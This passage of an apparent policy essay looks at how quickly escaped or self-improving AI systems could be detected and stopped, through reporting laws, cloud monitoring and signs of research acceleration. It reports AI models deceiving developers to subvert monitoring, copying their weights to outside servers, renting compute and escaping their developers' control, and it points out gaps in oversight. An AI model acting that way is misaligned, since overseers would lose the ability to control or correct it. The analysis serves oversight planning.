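Stored copies are harder to deal with than running ones. A model's weights can sit on ordinary disks, where they use no chips and generate no suspicious traffic. Responders could never be sure they had deleted every stored copy. But a stored copy can do nothing until someone or something runs it on suitable hardware, so cloud companies would have to keep watching for new running copies long after the last known one had stopped.

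### Another country's data centre

Intelligence analysts who identify a concealed project tell their own government, which must then decide whether to share the evidence with allies. Only the state where the machines are located can order them shut down. Other governments can negotiate, impose sanctions, or use sabotage or force, though international law permits the last two only in narrow circumstances.

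Secret nuclear programmes suggest how long a response can take. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in September 2007, about six months after obtaining decisive evidence. The exposure of Iran's Natanz plant in 2002 led to negotiations that produced an agreement limiting Iran's enrichment only in 2015, although Iran had suspended enrichment for part of that time. Three months is therefore a fast response to another state. If the response took six months, the two lags in the first example would add up to a year, during which time horizons would grow tenfold. A treaty could save time by settling in advance who may inspect a site and what happens if the host refuses.

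### What must companies report?

Reporting duties could shorten the delay in responding by alerting people outside a company sooner. SB 53, whose reporting section CounselStack reproduces, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

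Fifteen days is short if horizons double every 3.6 months, because they grow by about 10% in that time. If they doubled every 12 days, they would grow 2.4-fold. The fifteen days also start only at discovery, so the law can't shorten the detection lag.

The definition of an incident is a greater limitation. DWT's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) lists three kinds: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; and loss of control that causes death or injury. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes another, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

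An agent that quietly rented a thousand chips would not meet the definition unless it had also deceived its developer in this way or someone had been hurt. Even a model that copied itself to an outside server might not meet it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law.

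SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. The state could learn of a self-improvement loop this way before any harm occurs, if the developer has assessed the risk and describes it frankly. The state can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. The law doesn't mention cloud companies as recipients, though one of them may be best placed to cut off an escaped system.

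The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Companies that signed the accompanying code of practice accepted deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious security breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other serious harms. The code counts a model's theft of its own weights as a security breach, so it covers the start of an escape better than California's law does. But it doesn't count renting chips or earning money as an incident.

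One European duty does depend on computing power. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training reaches 10^25 FLOP, or after the provider learns that it will. Leading developers routinely pass that threshold, so another notification would raise no alarm, and an escaped system would be very unlikely to send one.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that require incident reporting. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

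The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 is broader and much weaker. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, support its text, which appears in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta are not listed as supporters. The signatories commit in general terms to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information about "AI control incidents and other material precursor signals of serious harm". An AI acquiring resources could well count as a precursor signal, but the text neither defines the term nor sets a deadline. It also leaves open whether the signatories will set up a cooperation mechanism for such alerts.

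Developers also promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. That wording covers a model still inside the developer's systems, but not an escaped copy. The French group CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

| Measure | What starts the clock | Deadline | Would acquiring resources be enough? |
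|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | No, without injury, catastrophic harm or serious deception |
| EU AI Act and its code | Awareness of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days for companies that signed the code | No, though theft of a model's own weights counts |
| EU AI Act's training threshold | Training that reaches 10^25 FLOP | Two weeks | Only if the compute goes into a large training run |
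| Paris Call | Not specified | None | Possibly, if the signatories choose to include it |

### Are there earlier signs than new chips?

A company can start with the chips it already has, so a jump in hardware purchases may come late or never. Observers should therefore give more attention to how much of the company's research is done by AI, whether efficiency is rising faster than anyone can explain, and whether compute is moving from customers to internal research.

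Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company will consider it met when capabilities advance at twice their best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of the company, thinks, based on METR's findings, that Anthropic has already crossed it.

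Cotra also explains why researchers' productivity should change sooner than overall progress. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each normally contributes half and only software speeds up, software must advance three times as fast to double the overall pace. Developing software takes labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, a threefold speed-up needs nine times (3²) the labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain.

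By the same arithmetic, research labour would be at 2.25 times its old level when overall progress was only 25% faster, so a company that measured labour well could see the change early. But the squaring step assumes that extra labour can partly replace scarce experiments, which sceptics dispute, and staff may misjudge their own productivity.

Efficiency jumps are harder to interpret. If a model performs far better than its training compute would predict, the cause might be a self-improvement loop, or it might be better data, distillation, or a shift towards post-training. Someone with the developer's research records could tell these causes apart, but an outsider sees only the finished model, often months later.

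All these signs depend on the developer's candour. Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. Without such access, even specialists can misjudge how much AI is speeding up progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's central estimate of about two.

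Companies may also hold back evidence from the authorities. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also says the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted documents. No court has tested these allegations yet, but they suggest how long a dispute over access can last.

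Outsiders can check electricity and chips without relying on a company's honesty, because a developer can't hide a substation the way it can redact a table of experiments. These checks mostly show only the total amount of hardware, so they are more useful when combined with internal figures. If a company reports that 30% of its compute goes to research, and outside estimates put its total at a million H100-equivalents, inspectors can check whether the job records show about 300,000 H100-equivalents used for research. They could then ask the company to explain any large mismatch.

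Internal signs are the most important ones to watch in the inside case, where new hardware looks like normal growth. They are of little use for detecting a concealed project, whose managers won't report them, or an escaped system, which has no managers to do so. In those two cases, chips, power and payments may be the first evidence outsiders get.

### What does a false alarm cost?

Stopping quickly is easiest to justify when it is cheap and reversible. At $3 per chip-hour, pausing 10,000 chips costs $30,000 for an hour and $720,000 for a day. If one alarm in 300 is real, pausing for an hour at every alarm costs $9 million per real case, and pausing for a day costs $216 million. At a site with a million chips, these costs are 100 times larger. A company therefore has good reason to pause a suspicious job briefly on weak evidence and to require stronger evidence before extending the pause.

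Too many false alarms weaken the response to real ones. Staff who have investigated hundreds of harmless warnings tend to expect the next one to be harmless, and managers may raise the threshold for stopping work. A cloud company that suspends an account over a false alarm may also interrupt a hospital or bank that depends on it.

Mistakes between states are much harder to reverse. A false accusation could wreck an agreement, and an attack on a wrongly suspected factory could kill people and start a war. Governments will therefore want more certainty before they act against another state, which further delays the responses that are already the slowest.

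Early signs of acceleration raise a similar difficulty. METR estimates the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.3 to 3 times, a range too wide to show whether it has passed a twofold threshold. If crossing that threshold required a halt to research, the company might have to give up months of work on ambiguous evidence while its competitors continued. If it required only closer outside inspection, a false alarm would do much less harm, and inspectors would already be in place if the next estimate was worse.
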